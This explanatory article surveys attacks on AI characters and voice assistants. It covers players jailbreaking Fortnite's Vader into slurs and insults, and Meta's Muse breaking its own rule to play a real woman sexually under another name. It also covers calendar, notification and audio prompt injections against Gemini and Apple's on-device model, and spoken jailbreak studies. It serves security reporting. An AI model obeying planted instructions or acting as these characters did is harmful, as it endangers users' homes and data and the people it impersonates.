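Epic had prepared one penalty beforehand. The company told Game File that if a player repeatedly tried to make Vader break his instructions, Vader would eventually leave the squad and the player could not recruit him again in that session. Leaving suits the character and limits the number of attempts. But the player could start another session, and as far as the clip shows, Loserfruit needed only one question.

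The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint about labour rather than security. It accused Llama Productions, the company that signs union contracts for Fortnite, of replacing performers' work with AI without bargaining over it.

### Which failures a word filter could catch

The easiest failure to catch is a character repeating a player's profanity. Vader's replies existed as text before they were spoken, so software could search each one for forbidden words. Epic said it had filters, but one of the most common swear words in English still got through before the hotfix.

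A word list can also fail because the character speaks its lines aloud. PC Gamer mentions that Vader fell for an old prank in which a made-up name looks harmless in writing but sounds obscene when spoken. A filter that checks only the text would let the name through, so it would also need to check how the words sound.

Some of the other echoes were in-jokes. Kotaku quotes Vader saying "Hawk Tuah", a sexual catchphrase that had spread online the year before, and PinkNews reports that he referred to "a Diddy party", an allusion to the allegations against the rapper. An operator could add such phrases to its list, but it would have to keep up with new online jokes, which players usually hear first.

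Insults to groups are harder to block. A list can contain the slur itself. The slur is also an old British word for a cigarette, but players of a shooting game rarely need that meaning, so Epic loses little by blocking it. But Kotaku's other examples contain no forbidden word. Asked about Pride Month, Vader called it "a fleeting celebration of identity" and told the player to "continue to cling to your delusions". He told somebody else that their performance suggested they were adopted. Blocking "Pride" or "adopted" would stop the character from answering decent questions, and some players would find the silence insulting too.

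A classifier that judges the meaning of a whole sentence could do better than a list, but it would still have to allow for Vader's character. It is acceptable for him to accuse a Jedi of having delusions. The remark about Pride Month has the same tone and is unacceptable only because of its target. A classifier trained on ordinary conversation might therefore block much of his in-character dialogue or, if the operator relaxed it to suit him, miss the Pride Month remark.

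One of the insults may not have come from an attack. A user who claimed to have asked Vader whether he spoke Spanish was told that it was "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders" with little strategic value. Epic had said that Vader would speak only English, and Game File suggested that this might explain the content of the reply, if not its tone. On that reading, the model was following two instructions, to speak only English and to sound like Vader, and a tester who checked each one separately could easily have missed the insult they produced together.

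A word filter would have even less to catch in Vader's advice, since neither of these two conversations needed a rude word. Game File describes him standing near an officially licensed Jeep and asking whether the player found the Wrangler less inspiring than expected. The player said yes, and Vader replied that he saw little purpose in it. The exchange hurt nobody, but a carmaker that licenses its vehicle to a game presumably doesn't want the game's characters to disparage it. GamesRadar+ reports that Loserfruit also got Vader to discuss romantic partners, which the leaked instructions seem to forbid.

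A good list of blocked words would probably have prevented the two clips that made the headlines, but hardly any of the others. Epic could not have prevented those by stopping Vader from reacting to players' remarks, because his reactions were the attraction. PC Gamer's writer disliked almost everything about the character but admitted enjoying the moment when Vader acknowledged Goku, a hero from a Japanese cartoon.

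### Letting players write the characters

Epic's own staff wrote Vader, but the company's "conversations" tool lets players write characters for the worlds they build, which Fortnite calls islands. Epic released the tool as an experimental feature on 16 April 2026, so builders could try it but could not publish islands that used it. *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (Epic Games, 2026) set the date for publication, and Epic's release notes for version 41.30 confirm that the feature is no longer experimental and that builders can now publish islands that use it.

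The tool splits the operator's job between the builder, who writes the persona, and Epic, which runs the model and adds its own safety layers. A builder could therefore design a character that misbehaves without players having to jailbreak it. Epic addressed this with rule 1.22 of its developer rules, which Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) dates to the day of the experimental release. A builder who breaks the rule can lose their account. Epic added other restrictions for the July launch and kept several from the Vader experiment, according to its questions-and-answers page and its guide for builders.

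| Restriction | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Parental permission | 16 May 2025 for Vader, kept for conversations | Vader required a parent's consent for players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that is higher. For conversations, parents turn on a setting that covers AI features across Epic's games. |
| Reporting | 16 May 2025, kept for conversations | Players can report what a character says. |
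| English only | 16 May 2025, kept for conversations | Characters reply only in English. |
| Rule 1.22 | 16 April 2026 | Builders may not create a persona that gives medical or mental health guidance, plays a romantic partner, or tries to get round Epic's safety systems. |
| Locked characters | 30 July 2026 | Builders cannot edit the voices and personas of 17 Fortnite characters. |
| No brand islands | In the guide for builders by the July launch | Islands made under a brand's own rules cannot use conversations. |

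Epic's list of locked characters includes only 17 of the 36 for which it supplies a voice and a persona, so builders can still rewrite the other 19. VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026) mistakenly reported that all 36 were locked. Locking a character stops a builder from turning Peely, Fortnite's banana character, into something vile, but a player could still talk him into it, as players did with Vader without being able to edit his persona.

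The exclusion of brand islands has more to do with what went wrong in 2025. Vader belonged to another company, had been famous for decades, and spoke in a beloved actor's voice. If Peely, Epic's own character, says something dreadful on somebody's island, it mainly embarrasses Epic.

The ban on romantic partners keeps builders away from a problem other companies have had. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* recalls that the games publisher Ubisoft had to alter a character in an experimental project because it behaved too seductively. Ubisoft could do this quietly because the public had not met the character. Players who have spent hundreds of hours with a companion may see any change to it as a change to someone's personality and resent it, as users of the Replika chatbot did in 2023 when the company stopped it from playing out erotic scenes.

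The model behind the characters has also changed. In April Epic named it as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Epic's questions-and-answers page now refers to language models that Epic hosts itself, with ElevenLabs still supplying the voices. Epic doesn't name the new models there or say when or why it switched, and VGC was still reporting Gemini in July. A different model has had different safety training, so a builder who tested a character on Gemini can't assume it will behave the same way now. According to Game File, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind Vader, also had safety settings that a developer could adjust. When Epic hosts its own models, it is responsible for providing an equivalent.

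No incident comparable to Vader's appears to have reached the press between the July launch and the middle of November 2026. This may be because Epic's safety layers work, but there are other possible explanations. A banana character swearing on a little-known island would attract much less attention for a streamer than Darth Vader swearing on his first morning. Epic's statistics for builders show how many players talk to the characters and how often, but not how often the characters misbehave. Epic has also said that it may limit how much players can use the feature, for capacity reasons. A limit would also give players fewer chances to keep trying until a character misbehaves.

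### Characters that accept the player's story

Players can manipulate a character without making it say anything forbidden. Where Winds Meet, a Chinese martial-arts role-playing game, includes characters driven by a language model. One player quoted by PC Gamer convinced a character that he had fathered her character's child, demanded child support, and then told him the child had died. PC Gamer's writer had done something similar in a prototype of another game, where he told a group of characters that they were in a cult and he was their leader. The characters were easy to manipulate this way, and the developer later gave up on the project.

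These are two anecdotes without success rates, but they point to a weakness that a persona makes worse. Players want a character to act like a good improviser, who accepts what a partner makes up and builds on it. But the model may have no source other than the conversation for what has happened in the story. If the game gives it no record that would confirm or rule out a pregnancy, the model has no basis for contradicting a player who claims one.

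Lying to a character in Where Winds Meet gave the player a good story. It would matter more with the Fortnite character who decides whether a player may enter the tournament, because a player who could convince him of anything could cheat. The builder can reduce this risk by using ordinary code to check facts such as the player's level, which the game already stores. Epic's tool also lets builders update the character's information during the game, so he has the correct level when a player lies about it. The character then only has to judge whether the player was persuasive, which is the part that needs a language model.

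The invented story can also be about a real person. Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026) describes a test of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, that the news site 404 Media published on 12 November 2026. Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer from New York, that they practised talking to her on chatbots. She posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention, and Muse agreed to play her. When she asked that the character not say no to anything, Muse refused, replying that it would not turn a real person into someone who consents to anything sexual.

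Vanniall then proposed a character called Vee who was only "inspired" by her. Muse answered that it could invent somebody who shared a few general traits with her, but could not keep Vanniall's identity under a different name. It then did so anyway. Its pictures of Vee drew on public photographs of Vanniall and looked very much like her, and they included a necklace in which she had carried her kitten's ashes. Within a few messages the character moved from small talk to insistent flirting, and then to a sexual encounter at the convention stand. Vanniall had chosen that setting because a fan had behaved badly towards her there in real life. Muse never suggested stopping, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women*.

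Muse stated the rule correctly before breaking it. The refusal seems to have depended on Vanniall's name, and a new name got past it even though her face, clothes and history were still in the conversation. When she pointed this out, Muse agreed that it had in effect been playing her. That admission is weak evidence of what the model could have detected earlier, because chatbots often agree with users who challenge them. It does suggest that a separate check, given the whole conversation and asked directly whether Vee was a real person, might have detected the resemblance.

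Samantha Cole, the journalist who wrote the article, repeated the test on a new account that held almost no information about her. After a few prompts, Muse played her in an explicit scene without raising the distinction between a real person and a character inspired by one. It also made a picture of her from a photograph on her publisher's website but refused to make a more explicit one. It had made suggestive pictures of Vanniall but no nude ones. In these two tests, Muse enforced its limits on pictures more firmly than its limits on playing real people.

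This is still a jailbreak, but the person it harms may be outside the conversation and may never learn of it. Meta did not respond to the specific tests. It referred 404 Media to its general position that Muse is for people over 18 and doesn't block legal adult behaviour.

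## Hijacking a voice assistant through the messages it reads

An attacker can hijack a voice assistant even when its user is honest. When the user asks what is on her calendar tomorrow, the software adds her appointments to the model's input, including any that a stranger wrote. If an appointment contains instructions, the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant directly.

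The user only asked about her appointments, which is what the assistant is for, and she didn't open an attachment or follow a link. Any tool call that results from her request will still run with her permissions.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three abilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data from an assistant: reading private information, taking in text that an attacker can influence, and sending information out. An assistant that reads email has the first two, since an inbox contains private messages and anyone who knows the address can send a message to it.

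Stolen data can leave by less obvious routes than email. When an assistant opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and that address can contain stolen text. Loading an image works the same way. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. In 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that one email could plant instructions that Copilot carried out later, when the recipient asked about something unrelated. The data left in the request for an image that the software loaded automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything and saw no sign of the theft. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack on real users.

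According to Willison, companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the stolen data took. The model remains just as easy to mislead, but the attacker no longer receives the data.

That repair doesn't help much when the attacker wants an action instead of information. A burglar who gets an assistant to open a window doesn't need any data back from it. The assistant only has to be able to read text he supplies and call a tool that opens the window. An assistant that controls a house can therefore be dangerous with just those two abilities, even if it has no access to private data.

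Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent data theft, but each is also a reason to own an assistant. An assistant that ignored all text from strangers, for example, couldn't read out a message from a delivery driver.

### Calendar invitations used against Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair tried indirect injection on Google's Gemini on the web and on phones, and on the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. Most of their attacks began with a calendar invitation that had instructions in its title, and the attacker needed only the victim's email address.

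Whether the invitation reaches the calendar depends on a setting. Google lets users choose to have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. Google warns that the "known senders" option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, and the researchers think this discourages people from choosing it. The option also wouldn't block invitations from a colleague or a former partner.

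The invitation does nothing until the user asks about her events. Gemini has a main model that plans the work and separate components, called agents, for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Google had partly guarded against this attack by allowing only the main model to start an agent, so a hostile title can't make the calendar agent switch on the boiler. But the calendar agent reports the titles back to the main model, which can start the home agent. The researchers got past the restriction by having the planted instruction take effect a turn later, when the user said something ordinary such as "thanks". Johann Rehberger, another security researcher, had published this technique earlier as "delayed tool invocation".

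The researchers, using only their own accounts, opened the connected windows in an apartment, turned on its boiler and switched its lights. They also made an Android phone join a Zoom call and stream video of its owner. In another demonstration, Google Assistant answered a question about meetings with a false medical result and a string of abuse. The paper lists 14 scenarios and rates the risk of each.

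| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing the titles of meetings, phishing |
| High | Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching the lights, finding the user's location |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file to the phone |
| Low | Disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory |

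Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) are rated high or worse, although the paper gives the figure as 73%. Two scenarios have less evidence than the others. The paper describes the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft, and it relies on Rehberger's earlier demonstration for disinformation.

#### What the ratings measure

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They grade each threat's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They rate opening the windows as critical because somebody outside could photograph the user at home. They rate the risk of burglary as severe, one grade lower.

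The grade for likelihood is an average of six scores from 0 to 3. They cover the equipment and skill an attacker needs, how often he has an opportunity, what he must know beforehand, how long he must prepare, and what the user has to do. By the paper's description, most of the attacks score

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". None of the six scores records how often Gemini obeyed the planted instruction. "Very likely" therefore means that many people could easily attempt the attack, and an attack that worked once in fifty attempts would get the same grade as one that always worked. The demonstrations prove that the effects were possible in a product on sale, but they don't provide an attack success rate.

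#### Google's defences

The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025. In a statement sent to them on 26 June, Google said it had added several layers of defence. Gemini now asked for explicit approval before risky operations, including control of devices. Google had also tightened the handling of suspicious web addresses and improved the classifiers that look for injected instructions. Its staff had rerun the original attacks with many variations. Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks had opened real windows.

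Nassi and colleagues estimated the risk that would remain if an assistant had five defences they recommended, such as isolating agents from one another and asking for confirmation after the assistant has read outside material. They concluded that no threat would rate above medium. The estimate assumes that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If preparation took weeks instead of months, the score would be 1.33 and the worst threats would rate as high. The researchers didn't test the assumptions. The next attack on Gemini gives a reason to doubt them, although Google's defences weren't identical to the five in the estimate.

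### When the user and the record disagree

On 17 August 2025, 52 days after Google's statement, the security firm SafeBreach reported a way around the new defences. SafeBreach employs Yair and had taken part in the calendar research. It published the details on 3 June 2026 in *Gemini’s Secret Affair*.

This time the hostile text arrived in a message notification. It could come from any app that can show notifications on the phone, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and the text messaging app. The attack began when the user asked Gemini to read out their incoming messages.

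Some of the damage required no tool call. Gemini could announce a message that nobody had sent, such as a request from the user's manager to upload documents to a particular folder. The attacker didn't need to know the manager's name, because the planted text could have the model use the name of a real sender from the other notifications, so the same text could work on many people. Asking for confirmation before each tool call wouldn't prevent this, because Gemini only speaks and the victim uploads the documents.

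Opening a window did require a tool call, and Google's defences initially blocked it. Delayed tool invocation, which had worked in the calendar study, failed every time. By trial and error, the SafeBreach researcher found that a plain "yes" would still open the window if Gemini had just asked whether the user wanted it open. He inferred that a check compared the assistant's last output with the user's reply and allowed the action if the reply made sense as agreement.

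That check is reasonable in a typed conversation, where the user can see the question above her answer. In a spoken conversation, SafeBreach made the text that the system kept differ from what the user heard. The system's record contained a question about opening the window, but the user heard a harmless question, such as whether that was all she needed, and answered "yes" to that. In one variant, Gemini also spoke the question about the window, but in a language the user didn't know, so she took it for a glitch. In another, the speech software didn't read that question aloud.

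The user's "yes" wasn't consent to opening the window, because she was answering something else. But the record contained both a question about the window and her "yes", so anyone who later read it to find out why the window had opened would probably conclude that she had asked for it to be opened.

In SafeBreach's earlier tests, delayed tool invocation couldn't make Gemini save anything to its long-term memory or schedule a repeating task, and the firm suspected that Google protected these features with a stricter check. When the record contained the same faked "yes", Gemini saved a false name for the user and scheduled a daily task to read out her recent messages at 8 p.m. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so a message sent to her phone could later affect what she hears from a speaker in the kitchen.

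#### Hands-free use and the open microphone

People who are holding their phones can swipe down and read their notifications, so they have little reason to ask for them aloud. The most likely victims are those who do ask, and they are often driving or cooking and less able to look at the screen. In the variant where the speech software skipped the question, the screen still displayed it, so a glance would have revealed the attack.

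Gemini also opens the microphone automatically when it asks a question. Most people will answer a voice assistant that is waiting for a reply, if only to finish the exchange, whereas in a typed chat they can ignore an odd question and close the window. An attacker who controls what the assistant asks can therefore get the extra turn that a delayed attack needs, and more turns after that.

A user's "yes" sounds the same whether she is agreeing to open a window or responding to the end of a list of messages. A button labelled "Open window" would at least show her what she was agreeing to. A voice assistant could come closest to this by having ordinary software, not the language model, announce the pending action and asking the user to repeat it. This would be tiresome for switching on a reading lamp but reasonable for unlocking a front door.

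An open microphone also doesn't establish who is answering. T3's *Google Home’s new updates include smoother Gemini responses, Nest Cam improvements* reports that Google's home speakers had been saying they didn't understand, even though nobody was talking to them. T3 describes this as an annoyance, not as part of an attack. But a speaker that mistakes background noise for a request might also mistake someone else's "yes" for the user's. This risk is separate from that of instructions an attacker deliberately hides in sound.

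#### The repair

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025, 89 days after SafeBreach's report, that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. If the classifier recognises the hostile text, the false question never enters the conversation. But the repair, as SafeBreach describes it, does not ensure that the record matches what the user heard. Hostile text that the classifier misses could exploit the same weakness, unless Google has also changed the confirmation check without announcing it.

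SafeBreach wants companies to track every channel between the assistant and its user, including output that the user can't perceive. The firm sells security products and gains from alarming findings, but Google acknowledged these vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same account of the repair and singles out driving as a concern. Neither SafeBreach nor SecurityWeek mentions an attack on real users or says whether Google looked for one.

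The episode shows that an experienced researcher could get past a major company's layered defences by trial and error, within weeks and without a cluster of processors. It doesn't refute the estimate by Nassi and colleagues, because Google may not have used all five of their defences.

### Apple's on-device model

Apple took a different approach with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. A small language model runs on the phone or computer itself, a larger one runs on Apple's servers, and other companies' apps can use the small one through the operating system. In April 2026 the research team of RSAC, which runs a large security conference, published an attack on the small model in RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*

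The researchers imagined an app that uses the model to process emails or web pages partly written by an attacker. As far as they could tell, Apple filtered both the model's input and its output, and no app could avoid either filter. An attack therefore had to make the model abandon the app's task and get past both filters. The researchers combined an existing technique for overriding instructions with a disguise that hid the forbidden words from the filters but not from the person reading the screen. As in the Gemini attack, the safeguard checked a different version of the text from the one the user received.

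RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, the technical account, describes how the team tested the attack. They prepared three sets of text: tasks that an app might give the model, offensive or harmful sentences, and Wikipedia paragraphs to serve as innocent surrounding text. For each of 100 prompts, they drew one item at random from each set and combined them with the attack inside. The attack succeeded on 76% of the prompts, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

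The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model produced the sentence the attacker had chosen. They didn't take anybody's data. They suggest that an attacker might have reached the health records in a fitness app or the family videos in an editing app, but they add in their technical account that the harm depends on what the app's developer lets the model read and do. In an app that only summarises web pages, an attacker could still do harm by showing the user an insult or a convincing request to log in somewhere, but this falls far short of controlling the phone.

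RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than a million people were already using apps vulnerable to the attack. It counted App Store reviews of the apps that Apple had advertised as using the model, and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review. That tenfold range accounts for most of the spread in the estimate. RSAC saw no sign of real attacks on these users.

The team reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which it released on 24 March 2026. It also reviewed the technical account before publication. RSAC advises people to update but does not report how often the attack succeeds against the updated systems.

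heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* attributes the weakness mainly to the small local model, since experts generally consider weaker models easier to attack. This creates an awkward trade-off for Apple, which promotes on-device processing as a protection for privacy. Keeping a message on the phone stops a company's servers from storing it, but it does nothing about a hostile instruction inside the message. Nassi and colleagues had also mentioned Apple Intelligence in a warning about future attacks. It summarises notifications automatically, so a stranger's text can reach a model before the user has asked for anything.

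RSAC tested the model the way other apps use it and did not test Siri. The 76% success rate therefore doesn't apply to Apple's new assistant, which came later and uses newer models.

### Why Siri was late

In June 2024, Apple announced a more personal Siri that was supposed to find information in a user's apps and act on it. In March 2025, the company told journalists that the work would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year". Apple gave no reason for the delay in the statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*.

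Willison had "a hunch" that the delay might have to do with security, because the planned Siri would combine private data, tools and messages from strangers. He had warned about this kind of personal assistant in 2023 and thought the problem was no closer to a solution. His argument shows that Apple had good reason to worry about prompt injection, but he neither had nor claimed inside information, so it isn't evidence that this worry delayed the product.

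In interviews in June 2025, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, explained the delay by saying that the company hadn't been able to make the first version reliable enough in time. Prompt injection could have been part of that problem, since an assistant that obeys strangers' emails is unreliable. But an assistant that often misunderstood its owner would also have been unreliable enough to delay.

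Reporting from 2026 supports Willison's description of the risk more than his guess about what delayed Siri. Scientific American wrote in June that the new Siri combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and that no independent researchers had yet tested it in real-world use. The article doesn't attribute the two years of delays to prompt injection. Apple did cite security when it announced that the new Siri wouldn't come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union at launch, but that dispute was about a competition law, which Apple said would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to users' data.

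### The assistants at the beginning of December 2026

The new Siri reached the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). Later that month, Apple was still calling it a beta and asking users to join a waiting list (SlashGear, *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*). It works on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models and can search messages, emails and photos to answer a question. *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains how to restrict that access. Private data is the part of the trifecta that a user can most easily remove.

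The Indian Express' *Apple 27.3 updates expand Siri AI to more apps* reports that a test version of Apple's next update lets Siri carry out tasks in 16 of the company's own apps, including Mail, Messages and Safari. Siri can schedule a message to friends, for example, which also gives it a way to send information out. Semana's *Siri dejaría de ser un simple asistente*, citing the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, says support for other companies' apps isn't due before spring 2027.

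The third test version of Apple's update, which developers received on 30 November, fixed a fault that sometimes let Siri display information from locked apps without first asking for the owner's password or face recognition. Apple plans to release the finished update in December, according to *Siri пробила защиту iPhone*, a Russian report. The fault wasn't a prompt injection, because it involved no hostile text. But such locks are supposed to hold even when a model has been misled, and this one sometimes failed without an attacker.

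Gemini for Home, Google's assistant for speakers and smart displays, is also still in what the company calls early access. Google announced in November that the assistant handles everyday requests up to 20% faster and is coming to six more countries, including India and Brazil. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that some users are warming to it after a difficult start.

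Another change in November bears more directly on spoken consent. GoogleWatchBlog's *Smart Home* (2026) reports that Gemini Live, the mode for free-flowing conversation, is gaining the ability to set timers and switch off lights. Google also fixed a fault that made Gemini lose track of short follow-ups, such as "turn it back on" after a request about the living-room light. The software has to use the record of the conversation to interpret such a remark. SafeBreach's attack depended on this same ability, which people want an assistant to have.

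Nassi and colleagues, SafeBreach and RSAC didn't test Amazon's Alexa+, which also lets a language model choose tool calls. Their results give Amazon good reason to check how Alexa+ handles text from strangers, but they don't show how often an attack on it would succeed.

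## Attacks carried in sound

In a chained voice assistant, speech recognition discards most of what a voice contains. "Turn on the lights" becomes the same four words whether a child shouts it or an adult mumbles it. An audio-language model turns the sound into tokens or other numerical values that keep some of the accent, speed, tone and background noise. Developers want this because the model can then detect that a speaker is upset or that a smoke alarm is going off. But the way a request sounds can also affect whether the model obeys it. A model that learned to refuse a request in writing, or in an ordinary voice, may obey it in a different voice.

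A check that reads only a transcript can't distinguish between two recordings of the same words, even if the model refuses one and answers the other. An attack may even contain no words, only noise that a transcriber would ignore. Sound can also make a chained assistant's speech recognition produce a false command, but that command then appears in the transcript, where a check might find it.

### Inaudible commands to earlier assistants

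Attacks through sound are older than language-model assistants. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent voice commands to phones and speakers as ultrasound, which people can't hear. Microphones aren't supposed to pick it up either, but their output is slightly distorted. If s is the incoming sound, the output is roughly

A × s + B × s²,

where A and B are constants and B would be zero in a perfect microphone. When an ultrasonic signal rises and falls in strength with a recorded voice, the squared term contains a copy of that voice at its normal pitch. The device filters out the ultrasound and passes the copy to its speech recognition.

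The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 devices that Zhang and colleagues tried, which used seven speech systems including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Its range depended on the microphone and varied from 2 cm to 175 cm, with 165 cm for an Amazon Echo. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with recorded office noise in the background, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. It still recognised the shorter "Hey Siri" 90% of the time with street noise.

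Later research improved both the defence and the attack. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a detector called EarArray, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. The University of Texas at San Antonio describes an attack called NUIT that plays inaudible commands through ordinary loudspeakers, such as those of a television showing a YouTube video or a laptop in a Zoom meeting, so the attacker doesn't have to be in the room. NUIT can also turn down the assistant's volume so that the owner doesn't hear it reply.

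All these attacks deliver a command that the assistant already accepts. Alexa in 2017 had a list of possible actions, so the worst an attacker could do was trigger the most dangerous one, and Amazon could remove that action or protect it with a code. With a language model, an attacker can use any sentence. They can change how the assistant answers later questions, or make it combine two useful abilities, such as reading the calendar and sending email, to steal information. The attack may also work when some words are lost, because a language model can often recover the meaning of a garbled sentence.

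### Jailbreaks by voice

A jailbreaker doesn't have to hide the sound from anyone. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) compared several kinds of spoken jailbreak on ten open models, including ones from Microsoft and Mistral. The models had between 3 and 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a test set written for text models, and had a speech synthesiser read them out. The models received only the sound. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgements agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

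Three of the attacks changed the words. The literal attack was a conventional text jailbreak read aloud, narrative framing put the request inside a role-play, and content dilution surrounded it with innocent tasks. Two others changed the recording, with twenty tries allowed per request. Acoustic variation changed the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender or speed. Signal variation altered an ordinary recording, for example by changing its pitch or adding echo or noise.

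Feng and colleagues then repeated the tests with two defences. One was VoiceShield, an input guard that screens each recording before the model receives it. The other was a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally.

| Average over ten models | No defence | Input guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
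| Literal attack | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Signal variation, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Acoustic variation, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

#### What the 45.8% means

Acoustic variation has the highest success rate, but an attack counts as successful if any of its twenty recordings works. If every recording had the same independent chance, a 3% chance would be enough to produce that rate, since 1 − 0.97²⁰ is about 46%. The figure shows that attackers gain by trying again with a different voice, but not that a strange voice is more likely than an ordinary one to get a harmful answer on any single try. The researchers ran the models without randomness, so playing the same recording twenty times would not have helped the attacker.

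The variations also included translation, and 1,717 of the 2,000 recordings were in a language other than English. A transcript shows a change of language, so the result for signal variation is better evidence of what a transcript leaves out. Those recordings kept the same English words, and processing the sound raised the success rate from 7.1% to 22.3%, again with twenty tries.

Narrative framing succeeded in 37.6% of cases with one try. Each request took about 12 seconds to write, synthesise and run, while twenty acoustic variations took about 75 seconds. Telling a story is probably the better way to jailbreak a commercial product, and game characters are designed to take part in stories.

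The averages also combine very different results from individual models. The narrative attacks worked 86% of the time on Mistral's Voxtral Small but only 9% of the time on MOSS-Audio-4B, a smaller open model. But MOSS-Audio-4B also refused 56% of the harmless requests with no defence in place, so much of its apparent safety may just come from a general tendency to refuse.

#### What the defences cost

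The input guard, VoiceShield, nearly eliminated literal attacks and more than halved the success of narrative framing. It hardly affected acoustic variation, which still worked 44.1% of the time. VoiceShield is built on Whisper, a speech recognition model, and processes the recording itself, so giving a guard access to the sound isn't enough to stop these attacks. VoiceShield may have learned to recognize harmful requests in too few voices or languages, but the study didn't test these explanations separately. Its delay of about 0.14 seconds would be acceptable in a spoken conversation.

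The defensive prompt cut the success rate of acoustic variation attacks to 9.8%, but it also made the models refuse 46.1% of the harmless requests, up from 17.1%. Many of those requests touch on sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin. A household that mostly asks about the weather would therefore meet far fewer refusals. The refusals would be a bigger problem for a game character that is supposed to talk about crime and murder.

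The prompt made some attacks more successful. The success rate of acoustic variation rose from 12% to 22% against MOSS-Audio-4B, and that of content dilution rose from 39% to 50% against Voxtral Small. The prompt worked much better than average on MiDashengLM, where the success rate of acoustic variation fell from 60% to 23% and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%. An operator would have to test such a prompt on its own model.

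All the harmless requests were in the same neutral voice of a middle-aged man, so the study doesn't show whether its defence would refuse children or people with strong accents more often than others. This matters for a voice assistant that anyone in a home can use.

### Recordings with hidden instructions

AudioHijack, which its developers presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, is a prompt injection hidden in a recording. A user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a song without knowing that someone has altered the audio. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the alteration as sounding much like natural echo. The attack works even if the attacker does not know what the user will ask. A transcript of the recording could look entirely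 innocent.

Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 open models. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across kinds of misbehaviour that included refusing a harmless request, passing on false information and making tool calls the user hadn't asked for. SpeechGPT resisted better than the others, with rates of 15% to 42% outside the tool tests. The researchers attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 sound tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in similar models. A smaller vocabulary represents sound more coarsely, which leaves an attacker less room for small changes but also loses detail that a developer may want.

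The attacker needs the model's weights, or parameters, to make the recordings. These are public for open models, but companies such as Google keep them secret for their main commercial models. The attack also worked on services run by Microsoft and Mistral, whose models are closely related to open ones. Success rates were between 52% and 98% when the researchers had prepared the recording on the matching open model, and between 14% and 65% on a larger Mistral model that shared only part of its design with the model used for preparation. These rates aren't comparable with the main result, because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on an open model.

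Warning the model in its prompt about such attacks made little difference to most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to review its own reply caught only 28% of the attacks. A detector that examined which parts of the input the model was giving weight to caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when the researchers adjusted the attack to evade it. An operator that rents a closed model usually can't inspect it this way. One model often asked the user to confirm before it sent an email, which was the main reason the attack that stole calendar entries succeeded on it only 59% of the time.

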